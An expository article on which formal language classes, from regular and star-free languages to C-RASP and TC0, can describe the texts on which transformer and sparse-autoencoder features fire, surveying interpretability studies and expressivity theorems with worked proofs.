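# Which formal language classes can capture what transformer features detect

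## Features as sets of texts, and the classes of formal languages

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside such a network represent. Much of it studies features, which are quantities that researchers can compute from the network's internal state and that are high on some texts and low on others. One feature may be high when a text mentions a certain bridge, another when a piece of computer code contains an error. Researchers can describe what a feature detects with an English sentence, a search pattern or a logical rule, and these forms differ in what they can express. Formal language theory classifies conditions on strings of symbols by the kind of machine that can check them, so it provides a scale for how expressive a description of a feature must be.

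### From text to feature

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that usually also carries information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a series of layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. For each pair of positions $i$ and $j$, the layer computes a score, which is the dot product of a linear function of vector $i$ with another linear function of vector $j$. For each $i$, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum, which gives weights that sum to one. The layer then applies a further linear function to every vector and adds the weighted average of the results to vector $i$. The second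 step passes each vector separately through a small feed-forward network. Models that generate text also use a mask, which gives every later position a weight of zero, so the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions and the many variants that theorists have studied.

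*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space, so that a concept is present to the degree that the activation vector points in its direction. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more of these directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular. If both are right, nobody can find the directions by inspecting single neurons, because single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

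A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the mixture apart. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes one number per dictionary entry,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

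where ReLU replaces negative values by zero, and a decoder adds the directions up again:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Training reduces the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and a penalty on the $f_i$ keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 of these entries were active on a token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so even a complete description of these features would leave up to 35% unexplained.

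A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations whose value at a token is a number that depends on the text up to that token. Single neurons and the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are both features in this sense. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, uses "concept" only for the natural-language description that people attach to the number.

### The feature language

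Formal language theory deals in sets, so the first step is to turn the number into a yes or a no. Let $\Sigma$ be the vocabulary of tokens and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all finite texts over it. Write $a_f(w)$ for the activation of feature $f$ at the last token of the text $w$, and choose a threshold $\tau$. The feature language is the set of texts on which the activation exceeds the threshold:

$$L_{f,\tau} = \{\, w \in \Sigma^* : a_f(w) > \tau \,\}.$$

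Looking only at the last token loses no information, because the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier activations. A feature's activation at the tenth token of a long text is the same as its activation at the last token of the first ten tokens alone. A text of a hundred tokens therefore amounts to a hundred membership questions, one for each prefix.

Theorists define the language of a whole transformer in almost the same way. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) defines a transformer as accepting a text if the dot product of a fixed vector with the last output vector is greater than zero. This becomes the definition of a feature language if the encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ replaces the fixed vector, the bias and the threshold shift the cut-off, and the network stops at the layer under study. Theorems about what transformers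 can recognise are therefore also theorems about features.

Some autoencoders have a built-in threshold. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three Qwen3 models with the JumpReLU activation function, which leaves a value unchanged above a cut-off and sets it to zero below. Each feature has its own learned cut-off, and $\tau = 0$ is a natural choice for these autoencoders. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which compares several SAE collections, notes that TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest features at each token, so whether one feature fires depends on how strongly the others do. The feature language still exists, since the text fixes all the activations, but a single dot product no longer determines whether a text belongs to it.

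A threshold discards the strength of the activation, and the loss can be considerable. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script and found that 25% of the tokens were Arabic where it was barely active, compared with 98% where its activation exceeded 5. "Arabic script" is thus a good description of the feature language defined by a high threshold, but a poor description of the one defined by a low threshold. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, makes a similar point about Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. In the median text that activates the feature at all, the bridge is irrelevant according to Anthropic's own scoring. A higher threshold removes such false positives but adds false negatives. Templeton and colleagues had observed the same blurring and suggested that weak activation may express low confidence or a related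 idea, or that the autoencoder may have separated the features badly. They also argued that the largest activations matter most to the model's behaviour, which is a fair reason to prefer a high threshold but does not determine which one to use.

Changing the threshold can change the class of a feature language. Suppose a feature's value is the share of a's among the tokens so far, which a transformer can easily compute with an attention step that weights all positions equally. With $\tau = 0$, the feature language contains every text with at least one a. With $\tau = \tfrac12$, it contains every text with more a's than other tokens. A machine with two states can check the first condition, but no machine with finitely many states can check the second, as shown below. A claim about the class of a feature language therefore has to specify the threshold.

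### Finite memory: regular and star-free languages

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. The regular languages are the sets of strings that such machines recognise.

A finite automaton that reads one letter at a time can check whether a text ends in *-ing* using four states: one for no progress, and one each for having just read *i*, *in* and *ing*. A letter that does not fit sends the automaton back to the first state, except that an *i* always leads to the second. The same condition can be written as the regular expression `.*ing`, where the dot stands for any symbol and the star for any number of repetitions, including none. Regular expressions in the strict sense use only union, concatenation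 and the star. The search patterns of many programming languages have extra operators and can describe more sets of texts. Stephen Kleene proved that regular expressions in the strict sense and finite automata define exactly the same languages. *How to prove that a language is regular or star-free?* (Pin, 2019) treats this theorem as the starting point of the subject.

Bricken and colleagues chose features of this simple sort for close study, and say they did so because these features were easy to analyse. They modelled DNA sequences as random strings over the letters A, T, C and G, and base64 text as random strings over its 64 characters. In each case the condition under test amounts to "a run of symbols from this list". The proxy for DNA, reduced to yes or no, had a correlation of 0.8 with the feature's activation.

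Within the regular languages there is a smaller class, the star-free languages. Their expressions may use union, concatenation and complement, where the complement of a set contains every string outside it, but no star. This sounds crippling and is less so than it sounds. The complement of the empty set, written $\emptyset^c$, is the set of all texts, so the condition "the last word is *then*, and *if* occurs somewhere before it" becomes

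$$\emptyset^c\;\textit{if}\;\emptyset^c\;\textit{then}.$$

Any number of words may stand between the two, so distance alone does not exclude a language from the class. Some kinds of repetition don't either. Pin shows that $(ab)^*$, the set containing the empty string, *ab*, *abab* and so on, is star-free because it contains exactly the strings that do not begin with *b*, do not end with *a*, and do not contain *aa* or *bb*.

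Star-free expressions cannot count modulo a number. The standard example is parity, the condition that a text contains an even number of *a*'s. (Strobl and colleagues use the odd version, its complement, which behaves the same way.) Parity is regular because a two-state automaton can recognise it by switching states at each *a*. A theorem of Marcel-Paul Schützenberger shows that it is not star-free. In a star-free language, once a block has been repeated enough times in a row, adding another copy never changes whether the text belongs, but adding an *a* always changes whether a text satisfies parity.

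### Nesting: grammars and the stack

For nested structure the usual tool is a context-free grammar, a list of rules for rewriting a symbol into other symbols, where a rule may mention the symbol that it rewrites. The grammar

$$S \to (\,S\,)\,S \qquad\qquad S \to \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ for the empty string, generates the correctly nested strings of round brackets. Starting from $S$, the first rule gives $(S)S$; applying it again inside the bracket gives $((S)S)S$; and erasing the remaining $S$'s leaves $(())$. The language of this grammar is Dyck-1. With $k$ kinds of bracket and one such rule for each, the result is Dyck-$k$.

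A machine can recognise these languages if it has a stack as well as finite states. A stack is an unlimited memory in which only the top item is accessible. The machine puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and at each closing bracket it takes one off and checks that the two are of the same kind. The string is correct if every pair agrees and the stack is empty at the end. The same machine can detect an unclosed bracket, because some bracket is open whenever the stack is not empty. This is closer to what a feature would track while a model is in the middle of a sentence or a program. A counter can replace the stack if there is only one kind of bracket, but with two or more kinds the machine must also remember their order, because after `([` the next closing bracket must be `]`.

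Dyck languages get so much attention because they represent the whole class of context-free languages. Strobl and colleagues cite a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger that every context-free language can be obtained by intersecting a Dyck language with a regular language and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. In this sense, bracket matching is the non-regular part of a context-free language.

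Let Dyck-$(k, D)$ be the set of strings in Dyck-$k$ whose brackets never nest deeper than $D$. Unlike Dyck-$k$, this language is regular for every fixed $k$ and $D$, because only finitely many stacks can occur and a finite automaton can have one state for each. The language is also star-free, which is a stronger property than being regular.

### Why counting defeats a finite automaton

The proof that unbounded nesting is not regular works by counting states. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Proving Non-regularity* (2022) present it using what they call distinguishable prefixes. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are distinguishable for a language if there is some continuation $x$ for which exactly one of $ux$ and $vx$ is in the language. An automaton for the language must be in different states after $u$ and $v$, because from the same state it would either accept both $ux$ and $vx$ or reject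 both.

This applies to the beginnings (, ((, (((, and so on in Dyck-1. For any two of them, one with $i$ brackets and the other with $j > i$, adding $i$ closing brackets balances the first but not the second, so they need different states. There are infinitely many of these beginnings, so no finite number of states is enough.

The same continuation distinguishes the two strings under the unclosed-bracket condition, because it leaves no bracket open in the first string and at least one open in the second. The argument also holds if the feature fires only at a depth greater than three. The text may first descend to any depth and come back up, and the automaton would have to keep track of the whole descent to know when the depth next passes three.

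A similar argument shows that majority, the condition that a text has more a's than b's, is not regular. Let $a^i$ and $a^j$ be beginnings made of $i$ and $j$ copies of *a*, with $i < j$. After $i$ further b's, the first text has equal numbers of a's and b's and is outside the language, while the second still has more a's and is inside. Majority is context-free, however, because a stack can hold the current surplus of either letter. Each new letter either adds to the surplus or cancels one opposite letter from it.

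The argument doesn't apply to parity, because there are only two kinds of beginning to tell apart, those with an even number of a's and those with an odd number. If two beginnings are of the same kind, adding the same continuation to each gives texts that are either both in the language or both outside it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem makes this exact by grouping together all beginnings that no continuation can distinguish. A language is regular exactly when the number of groups is finite, and that number is also the smallest number of states that an automaton for the language can have. Parity and majority both involve counting, but they differ in difficulty because parity needs only one bit of memory, while majority needs a number that can grow without limit.

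### "A and not B"

A feature can seldom be described by a single condition. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found did not fire on the prefix *al-*, the definite article; a second feature fired there instead. An accurate description of the first feature therefore has to be "Arabic script, and not the article". Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It therefore matters whether a class of languages is closed under intersection ("and") and complement ("not").

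Regular languages are closed under "not" and "and". Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a deterministic automaton for B gives an automaton for "not B". Running automata for A and B side by side, and accepting when both accept, gives "A and B". Star-free languages are also closed under both, since complement is one of their basic operations and "and" can be built from "or" and "not".

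Context-free languages are closed under "or", but not under "and" or "not". University of Illinois' *CS 273*, a course handout, gives the standard counterexample for "and". The strings $a^n b^n c^m$, with equally many a's and b's followed by any number of c's, form a context-free language, and so do the strings $a^m b^n c^n$. The strings in both languages are $a^n b^n c^n$, and no context-free grammar generates exactly that set. *Closure Properties of CFLs* gives a version in which the letters can appear in any order. "As many a's as b's" and "as many b's as c's" are each context-free, but their conjunction is not. Context-free languages can't be closed under "not" either, because "A and B" is the same as "not (not A or not B)", so closure under "or" and "not" would imply closure under "and".

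Combining two context-free conditions can produce one that is not context-free, as brackets in real text show. Condition A is "more round brackets have opened than closed so far", and B is the same condition for square brackets. Each is context-free because a single counter can check it, but "A and not B" is not context-free. The difficulty arises in texts that open some round brackets, then some square ones, then close round ones and finally square ones. The square brackets lie on top of the round ones in the stack, so to compare the round ones the machine has to discard the count of square brackets, which it still needs. One stack could handle both kinds if all text were properly nested, but real text also contains half-open intervals such as [0, 1) and list numbers such as 1), 2), 3).

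The intersection of a context-free language with a regular one is always context-free, because checking the regular condition does not require the stack. "A and not B" is therefore context-free whenever A is context-free and B is regular, as in "inside a bracket and not in a line that starts with #". It may not be context-free when A is regular and B is context-free. For example, let A be the regular language of two names separated by #, and let B be the pairs in A whose names differ. B is context-free because a nondeterministic stack machine can guess a place where the names disagree and check it. "A and not B" is then the set of pairs with identical names, which is not context-free if names can have any length.

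Matching names is an ordinary task for a model that reads code. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the name of a function when the function performs addition. In their examples, it fires on `bar` if the code has defined `bar` as a sum, and also if `bar` calls another function that adds. Deciding this in general requires comparing the name at the call with the name at the definition, but the comparison is regular if the names come from a fixed, finite set.

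Deterministic stack machines, which have at most one possible move at each step, recognize the deterministic context-free languages. This class is closed under complement ("not"), but not under intersection ("and"). The sets $a^n b^n c^m$ and $a^m b^n c^n$ are both in the class, as University of Iowa's *Example 6.2.3* points out, but their intersection is not.

### Class and length

Which class contains the feature languages of real transformers, and is there a description language of that class that people can use? The possible answers to the first question go beyond "regular" and "context-free", because theorists have also placed transformers in classes that cut across the Chomsky hierarchy. These include TC0, the problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates, and the languages definable in C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting earlier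 positions. On the second question, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) present a description language in *Semantic Regexes* that borrows the form of regular expressions but, as they note, is not regular, since its elements include whole fields of meaning such as "color".

Both questions presuppose that texts have no maximum length. Every real model accepts only a limited number of tokens, and this limit makes every feature language finite. A finite language is regular, and also star-free, because one can list its members. Strobl and colleagues defend studying unbounded strings on the grounds that a fixed maximum makes many of the classes identical. The classes describe how a condition behaves as texts grow, and adding or removing finitely many texts never moves a language from one class to another.

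A regular description is not always good enough in practice, because it can be very large, whether measured in listed texts or in automaton states. For example, of the strings of length 20 over the letters a and b, 431,910 have more a's than b's. A list of them is a correct star-free description of majority at that length, but a reader would learn less from it than from the words "more a's than b's".

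## What has been proved about the features a transformer can compute

A feature at layer $\ell$, together with its threshold, is a language recogniser with $\ell$ layers. So if a proof shows that no $\ell$-layer transformer can recognise a language, that language cannot be the feature language of any layer-$\ell$ feature in a model that meets the proof's assumptions. Positive results are less informative, because they show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

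Some proofs cover every number inside the network, not just the output. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) constructs a logical formula for each bit of each activation, and the formula is true at exactly those tokens where the bit is 1. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) does the same for each value that an activation can take. Both papers assume that activations have only finitely many possible values, as they do on a computer. A feature therefore has a formula under almost any rule for reading it off the activation vector, because we can list all the vectors on which the feature fires and join their formulas with "or". This works for a dot product with a threshold, for a TopK autoencoder in which features compete, and for a nonlinear probe (a classifier trained to read a quantity from the activations).

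### Reading the answer at a token or after the end

A theorist who treats a transformer as a recogniser must choose where to read its answer. Li and Cotterell add an end marker to the text and read the answer there, using a strict mask that lets a token attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. A feature's value at a token instead comes from a vector that contains the token's own embedding, so a feature can detect "the last token is b" without attention. With an end marker, the same condition is outside the class that Li and Cotterell derive, because attention without positional information can detect that a b occurred somewhere but not that nothing came after it.

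Converting between the two conventions is simple for the two logics of soft attention described below. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of languages that a logic can define when the answer appears after the end. The feature languages are then the sets

$$L = \bigcup_{\sigma \in \Sigma} L_\sigma\,\sigma \qquad\text{with every } L_\sigma \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

The feature checks the current token and then applies a condition from $\mathcal{C}$ to the text before it, possibly a different condition for each token. An impossibility proof that uses an end marker therefore also applies to features whenever the difficulty lies in the text before the marker.

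### Attention to one position: the star-free languages

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, replace softmax with unique hard attention. Each token copies information from the single highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost position. With a strict mask, no positional encoding, and the answer read at the last token, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. This holds even if tokens can attend only to earlier positions and ties always go to the rightmost one, which is the case that matters for features of a model that generates text.

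The proof depends on the set of possible vectors staying finite for texts of any length, even if the arithmetic uses exact real numbers. The set stays finite because every token starts with one of finitely many embeddings, and a layer combines the vector at a token with the vector at no more than one other position. A finite list of yes-or-no values per token can therefore describe the whole computation. The proof expresses such computations in B-RASP, a small programming language whose attention operation finds the nearest position that meets a condition and copies a yes-or-no value from it.

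B-RASP programs translate into linear temporal logic, and classical theorems identify the languages of that logic with the star-free languages. Its main operator for looking back is "since". The formula "$\phi$ since $\psi$" is true at a token if $\psi$ held at some earlier token and $\phi$ has held at every token in between. Writing $Q_\sigma$ for "this token is $\sigma$", the formula

$$Q_\# \wedge (Q_b \;\text{since}\; Q_\#)$$

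is true at a # if nothing but b's separates it from the previous #.

One B-RASP program recognises balanced strings of one kind of bracket, nested at most two deep. It first marks every adjacent pair `()` as matched. For each remaining bracket, it finds the nearest unmarked bracket, looking right from an opening bracket and left from a closing one, and checks that the two form a pair. Deeper nesting takes more rounds of marking, so a fixed number of layers can handle a fixed nesting depth.

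Unique hard attention cannot take averages, which is its main weakness as a model of real transformers. It therefore cannot compute majority, which a single softmax head can. Yang, Chiang and Angluin present hard attention as a stepping stone and cite evidence that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. So their result may fit features that depend on one earlier token better than features that depend on a proportion.

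The strict mask, which stops a token from attending to itself, also matters. Standard transformers lack this restriction, and in a hard-attention transformer without positional encodings, this reduces the class of recognizable languages to the star-free languages in which immediately repeating a symbol never affects membership. Such a transformer cannot distinguish *ab* from *aab*.

### Soft attention with rounding everywhere: past-only temporal logic

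Li and Cotterell keep softmax but assume that every number in the network, including every attention weight, comes from one finite set. With a strict mask and no positional encoding, these transformers are exactly as expressive as past-only temporal logic. Its formulas use $Q_\sigma$, the Boolean connectives and one operator, $\Diamond\phi$, which is true at a token if $\phi$ is true at some earlier token. The condition "the last word is *then*, and *if* occurs somewhere before it" is written $Q_{\textit{then}} \wedge \Diamond Q_{\textit{if}}$.

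Translating a transformer into this logic requires expressing the two sums in attention, the weighted average and the denominator of the softmax. A token's attention weights add up to one, so if $\delta$ is the smallest positive number available, at most $1/\delta$ positions can have a weight above zero. The weighted average therefore has a bounded number of nonzero terms. Its value depends only on how often each possible term occurs, and the logic can count up to any fixed bound. For instance, "at least two earlier a's" is $\Diamond(Q_a \wedge \Diamond Q_a)$. The denominator can have any number of nonzero terms, but none of them is negative, so the sum eventually reaches the largest available number and stays there. Counting up to a bound is therefore enough for this sum too.

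The converse requires a trick, because $\Diamond\psi$ must stay true however many earlier tokens satisfy $\psi$. If a layer spreads its attention equally over all of them, the weights round to zero once there are too many, and the layer no longer detects $\psi$. Li and Cotterell therefore mark each token that satisfies $\psi$ and at which this layer has detected an earlier $\psi$. Because detection eventually fails, the number of marked tokens is bounded, so a second layer can attend to them alone without its weights rounding to zero. For inputs of any length, $\Diamond\psi$ is then true exactly when at least one of the two layers detects an earlier $\psi$.

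Equivalently, a regular language is past-only exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. "An a, and later a b" qualifies because its automaton only moves forward. The language $(ab)^+$, which contains *ab*, *abab* and so on, does not, because its automaton alternates between two states. Bounded nesting also fails, because its automaton returns to earlier states when the depth comes back down.

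The restriction also applies to features, which can read their own token. Li and Cotterell prove that a formula with at most $K$ nested $\Diamond$'s has the same truth value after $u(st)^K s$ as after $u(st)^K$, for any strings $u$, $s$ and $t$. Let $u$ and $s$ be an opening bracket and $t$ a closing one, and add a closing bracket to both texts:

$$(\;\underbrace{()\cdots()}_{K}\;()\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\;\underbrace{()\cdots()}_{K}\;).$$

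The outer bracket is still open at the end of the left-hand text but closed at the end of the right-hand text. Both texts end in the same token, and no formula with $K$ nested operators can distinguish the parts before that token. So a feature that fires whenever a bracket is open is not past-only, even if brackets never nest more than two deep.

This argument applies only to extremely long texts. In the usual 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$, so about 16.8 million positions can share a token's attention before the weights round to zero. A formula that counts that high nests about that many operators, and the argument requires texts with at least $K$ repetitions. Rounding alone therefore gives little reason to expect that a real model cannot track brackets, although Li and Cotterell's trained models failed on such languages at a few hundred tokens.

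### Counting: C-RASP

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang relax the assumption that a transformer rounds every number to fixed precision. Their transformers round everything except the two sums over positions inside attention, which stay exact until the network has divided one by the other. The text starts with a special beginning token, a token may attend to itself, and the transformers use no positional encodings. These transformers recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs define, where the answer is read at the last token, as it is for a feature.

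A C-RASP program computes yes-or-no values and whole numbers at every token. Its basic conditions have the form "this token is $\sigma$". Programs can combine conditions with "and" and "not", count the positions up to and including the current one that meet a condition, add such counts and constants, and compare the totals. Counting is the only way to move information between positions. This program recognises Dyck-1, the correctly nested strings of one kind of bracket:

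```
opens  = number of "(" so far
closes = number of ")" so far
bad    = opens < closes
errors = number of positions so far where bad is true
accept = (opens = closes) and (errors = 0)
```

On the string `()())(` it computes the following values.

| | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| bad | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
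| errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The program accepts after two and after four tokens, where the string so far is correctly nested. At the last token the counts are equal again, but the string is wrong because its fifth bracket closed nothing, and `errors` still counts that position. The depth of a program is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. This program has depth two because `errors` counts positions where a comparison of counts holds. A feature for "some bracket is open" in correctly nested text needs only the comparison `opens > closes`, which has depth one.

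The equivalence preserves depth: programs of depth $k$ correspond to transformers with $k$ layers. To turn a program into a transformer, consider the comparison `opens − closes ≥ C` for some constant $C$. One attention head gives all positions equal weight, with value $+1$ on opening brackets, $-1$ on closing ones and $-C$ on the beginning token. At token $i$ the average is

$$\frac{\text{opens} - \text{closes} - C}{i+1}.$$

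Averages are rounded down, so a negative average never becomes zero, however long the text is, and the feed-forward step can determine its sign.

In the opposite direction, every feature at layer $\ell$ has a formula of depth at most $\ell$. The proof is by induction on layers. In the next layer, the network computes a query vector from each token to score other positions. Only finitely many query vectors are possible, so a formula can treat each one separately. Once the query is fixed, position $j$'s contribution to the numerator of attention depends only on the vector at $j$, and each bit of that contribution already has a formula by induction. The numerator is therefore a weighted sum of counts, one for each bit, and so is the denominator. Long division produces the bits of the quotient by comparing such sums, and the construction adds only one level of counting. The resulting formula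 is extremely long because it lists every possible query vector.

### More layers, more features

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang used the correspondence between layers and nested counts to prove that each additional layer lets transformers recognise more feature languages. Let $L_k$ be the set of texts made up of exactly $k$ alternating runs of a's and b's, starting with a's, so that $L_3$ is $a^+b^+a^+$. A transformer with $k+1$ layers can recognise $L_{k+1}$, but no transformer with $k$ layers can. These languages are easy for an automaton, which only has to move forward one state whenever the letter changes.

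The proof represents a text as a path on a grid that moves right for each a and up for each b. A depth-one comparison, such as "twice as many a's as b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A program contains only finitely many comparisons, so a large enough rectangle always contains a smaller one that none of the lines cross, and every depth-one comparison has a constant outcome there. Fixing the path before and after the smaller rectangle and replacing the comparisons with their known outcomes gives a program that is one level shallower and still correct for the remaining texts.

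Repeating this step leads to a program of depth one. Apart from the last token and the parts already fixed, the output of such a program depends only on the number of a's and b's, not on their order. But putting b's before a's in the free part of the path gives a text with $k+1$ runs, while putting the same letters there with the a's first gives $k+3$ runs. The program gives the same output for both texts, so it is wrong about one of them.

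The required depth also depends on which texts a feature has to distinguish. If every text is the beginning of a text in $L_{k+3}$, then $k+1$ layers are enough to determine whether all its runs have begun, but $k$ layers are too few. This saves two layers because the program doesn't have to check the first letter or rule out extra runs. A feature can therefore compute a condition correctly on ordinary text at a layer where no feature could compute it on all strings.

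Yang, Chiang and Angluin also prove a strict depth hierarchy for hard attention, using different languages. In one family, each language consists of the texts that contain a given number of a's in a row once all the c's are deleted.

### Which regular languages C-RASP contains

C-RASP contains some non-regular languages, such as Dyck-1, but not all regular ones. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which regular languages it contains and gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language is among them. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, the set of distinct effects that strings can have on the states of the language's smallest automaton. This set can be much larger than the automaton.

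The starting point is the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which states that a cascade built from two kinds of machine can simulate any finite automaton. In a cascade, each machine reads the input together with the states of the machines before it. One kind is the flip-flop, a one-bit memory that one symbol sets, another resets, and all others leave unchanged. The other is a machine based on a simple group, such as a counter modulo a prime number.

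C-RASP cannot define parity, so it cannot count modulo two. It also cannot define a flip-flop, which depends on which of two symbols came last, because counts do not preserve this information. A feature can read the token at its own position, but this helps only when that token is one of the two symbols. If other tokens can follow "on" and "off", a feature in this idealisation cannot determine which came last. Hard attention can, by attending to the nearest "on" or "off". C-RASP and the star-free languages are therefore incomparable, since C-RASP can define majority, which is not star-free, but cannot define the flip-flop, which is.

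Yang, Veseli and colleagues build C-RASP from a different component, a counter that holds any whole number and can go up or down. Later machines in the cascade receive only the results of comparing the counter with certain constants. For the regular languages in C-RASP, bounded counters are enough. A bounded counter is equivalent to a bounded Dyck-1 machine, which checks one kind of bracket up to a fixed depth. The team proves that cascades of these machines recognise exactly the regular languages in C-RASP, so every regular language this kind of transformer can compute can be built from checks of bounded nesting. These regular languages include all past-only languages and form a proper subset of the star-free languages.

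Their paper opens with two similar-looking languages, $(ab|bbaa)^*$ and $(ab|aabb)^*$, where the bar means "or". Let the height of a text be its number of a's minus its number of b's. In the first language, each ab block takes the height from 0 to 1 and back, and each bbaa block takes it from 0 to −2 and back. At height −1 the next letter must be b on the way down and a on the way up, so a recogniser has to track the direction. C-RASP can do this by subtracting the number of b's that have brought the height to −2 from the number that have brought it to −1. At height −1, the difference is 1 on the way down and 0 on the way up, and it is also 0 at the end of each block.

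In the right-hand language, each block raises the height from 0 to 1 or 2 and then returns it to 0. At height 1, a second *a* is allowed only if the block has not yet reached 2. The analogous difference, between *a*'s that reach height 1 and *a*'s that reach height 2, grows by one with every block *ab* and never shrinks, so it soon gives no information about the current block. A recogniser needs one bit that records whether the text has reached height 2 since it was last at 0, and this bit behaves like a flip-flop.

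No C-RASP program recognizes $(ab|aabb)^*$, because the language fails a condition that Yang, Veseli and colleagues prove for all regular languages in C-RASP. For any strings $x$ and $y$ and all sufficiently large $n$, replacing $(xy^n)^n$ with $(xy^n)^n x$ in a text, or the reverse, must not change whether the text belongs to the language. Take *baab* for $x$ and *ba* for $y$. The text $a\,(xy^n)^n\,abb$ belongs to $(ab|aabb)^*$, but inserting one more *baab* before the final *abb* gives a text that does not. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so languages that meet it still have to be checked with the full algorithm.

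### What positional encodings add

The exact results above assume that a transformer gets information about order only from its mask. Real models also have positional encodings, which make the vectors or the attention scores depend on position. An encoding adds basic conditions about positions to the corresponding logic.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin consider hard attention with sinusoidal encodings, which add sines and cosines of the position to the embeddings. If the frequencies are rational, these encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions, and hard-attention transformers that use them recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve without majority gates. These transformers can check whether a text has even length, but not whether it contains an even number of a's (parity), because the a's can be anywhere.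 With other encodings, hard attention can recognise some languages that are not regular, such as $\#a^m\#b^m\#$ if the encoding marks the middle of the text. The features of a model that generates text cannot use such an encoding, because the length of the text is not known in advance.

With rounding everywhere, a condition on position can add a language to the class. If a formula can test whether a position is even, it can define $(ab)^+$ by requiring that no a is at an even position, no b is at an odd one, and the last token is b. Li and Cotterell prove that each positional encoding corresponds to some set of positional conditions, but they leave open which conditions the common encodings provide.

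Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove an upper bound on what their own kind of transformer can compute with each of three position encodings: sinusoidal encodings; RoPE, which rotates the vectors that determine attention scores by an angle proportional to position; and ALiBi, which lowers a score in proportion to distance. C-RASP can describe all three kinds of transformer once it has two additional conditions, "$\phi$ held at the previous token" and "the position leaves remainder $r$ when divided by $m$". A given encoding may provide less than these conditions do. The depth hierarchy still holds, for another family of languages. The proof inserts filler symbols between the letters, which makes the previous token and the remainder uninformative.

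Programs can compute some features only if they can read the previous token, such as the one that detects $(ab|aabb)^*$. With that access, a program can check that the height (the number of a's minus the number of b's so far) stays between 0 and 2 and ends at 0, and that whenever an a brings the height to 2, the previous token was also an a. The exclusion of this language from C-RASP therefore applies to transformers without positional encodings and does not show a limit on the features of ordinary language models.

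### An upper bound without fixed precision

All these results limit the precision of the network's numbers or the form of its attention. More broadly, transformers recognise only languages in TC0, even if the number of bits in each number can grow polynomially with the length of the text. Yang, Veseli and colleagues cite this bound from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Chiang. It holds because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer adds, multiplies and divides numbers from all positions at once, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. The bound covers one pass through the network, not a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them again.

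Even this bound probably excludes some regular languages. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups and each token swaps two of the cups. An automaton with five states can track the ball, so checking whether it ends up under the first cup is a regular condition. If a feature could compute this condition for texts of every length, then TC0 would equal NC1, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but according to Yang, Veseli and colleagues, the question has been open for 40 years.

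### The standard examples side by side

The table lists the examples from formal language theory by class. It applies to transformers without positional encodings, with the answer read at the last token, as for a feature.

| Language | Regular | Context-free | Star-free | Past-only | C-RASP | TC0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token is b | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b came more recently than a, other tokens allowed | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
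| $(ab)^+$ | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Parity | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
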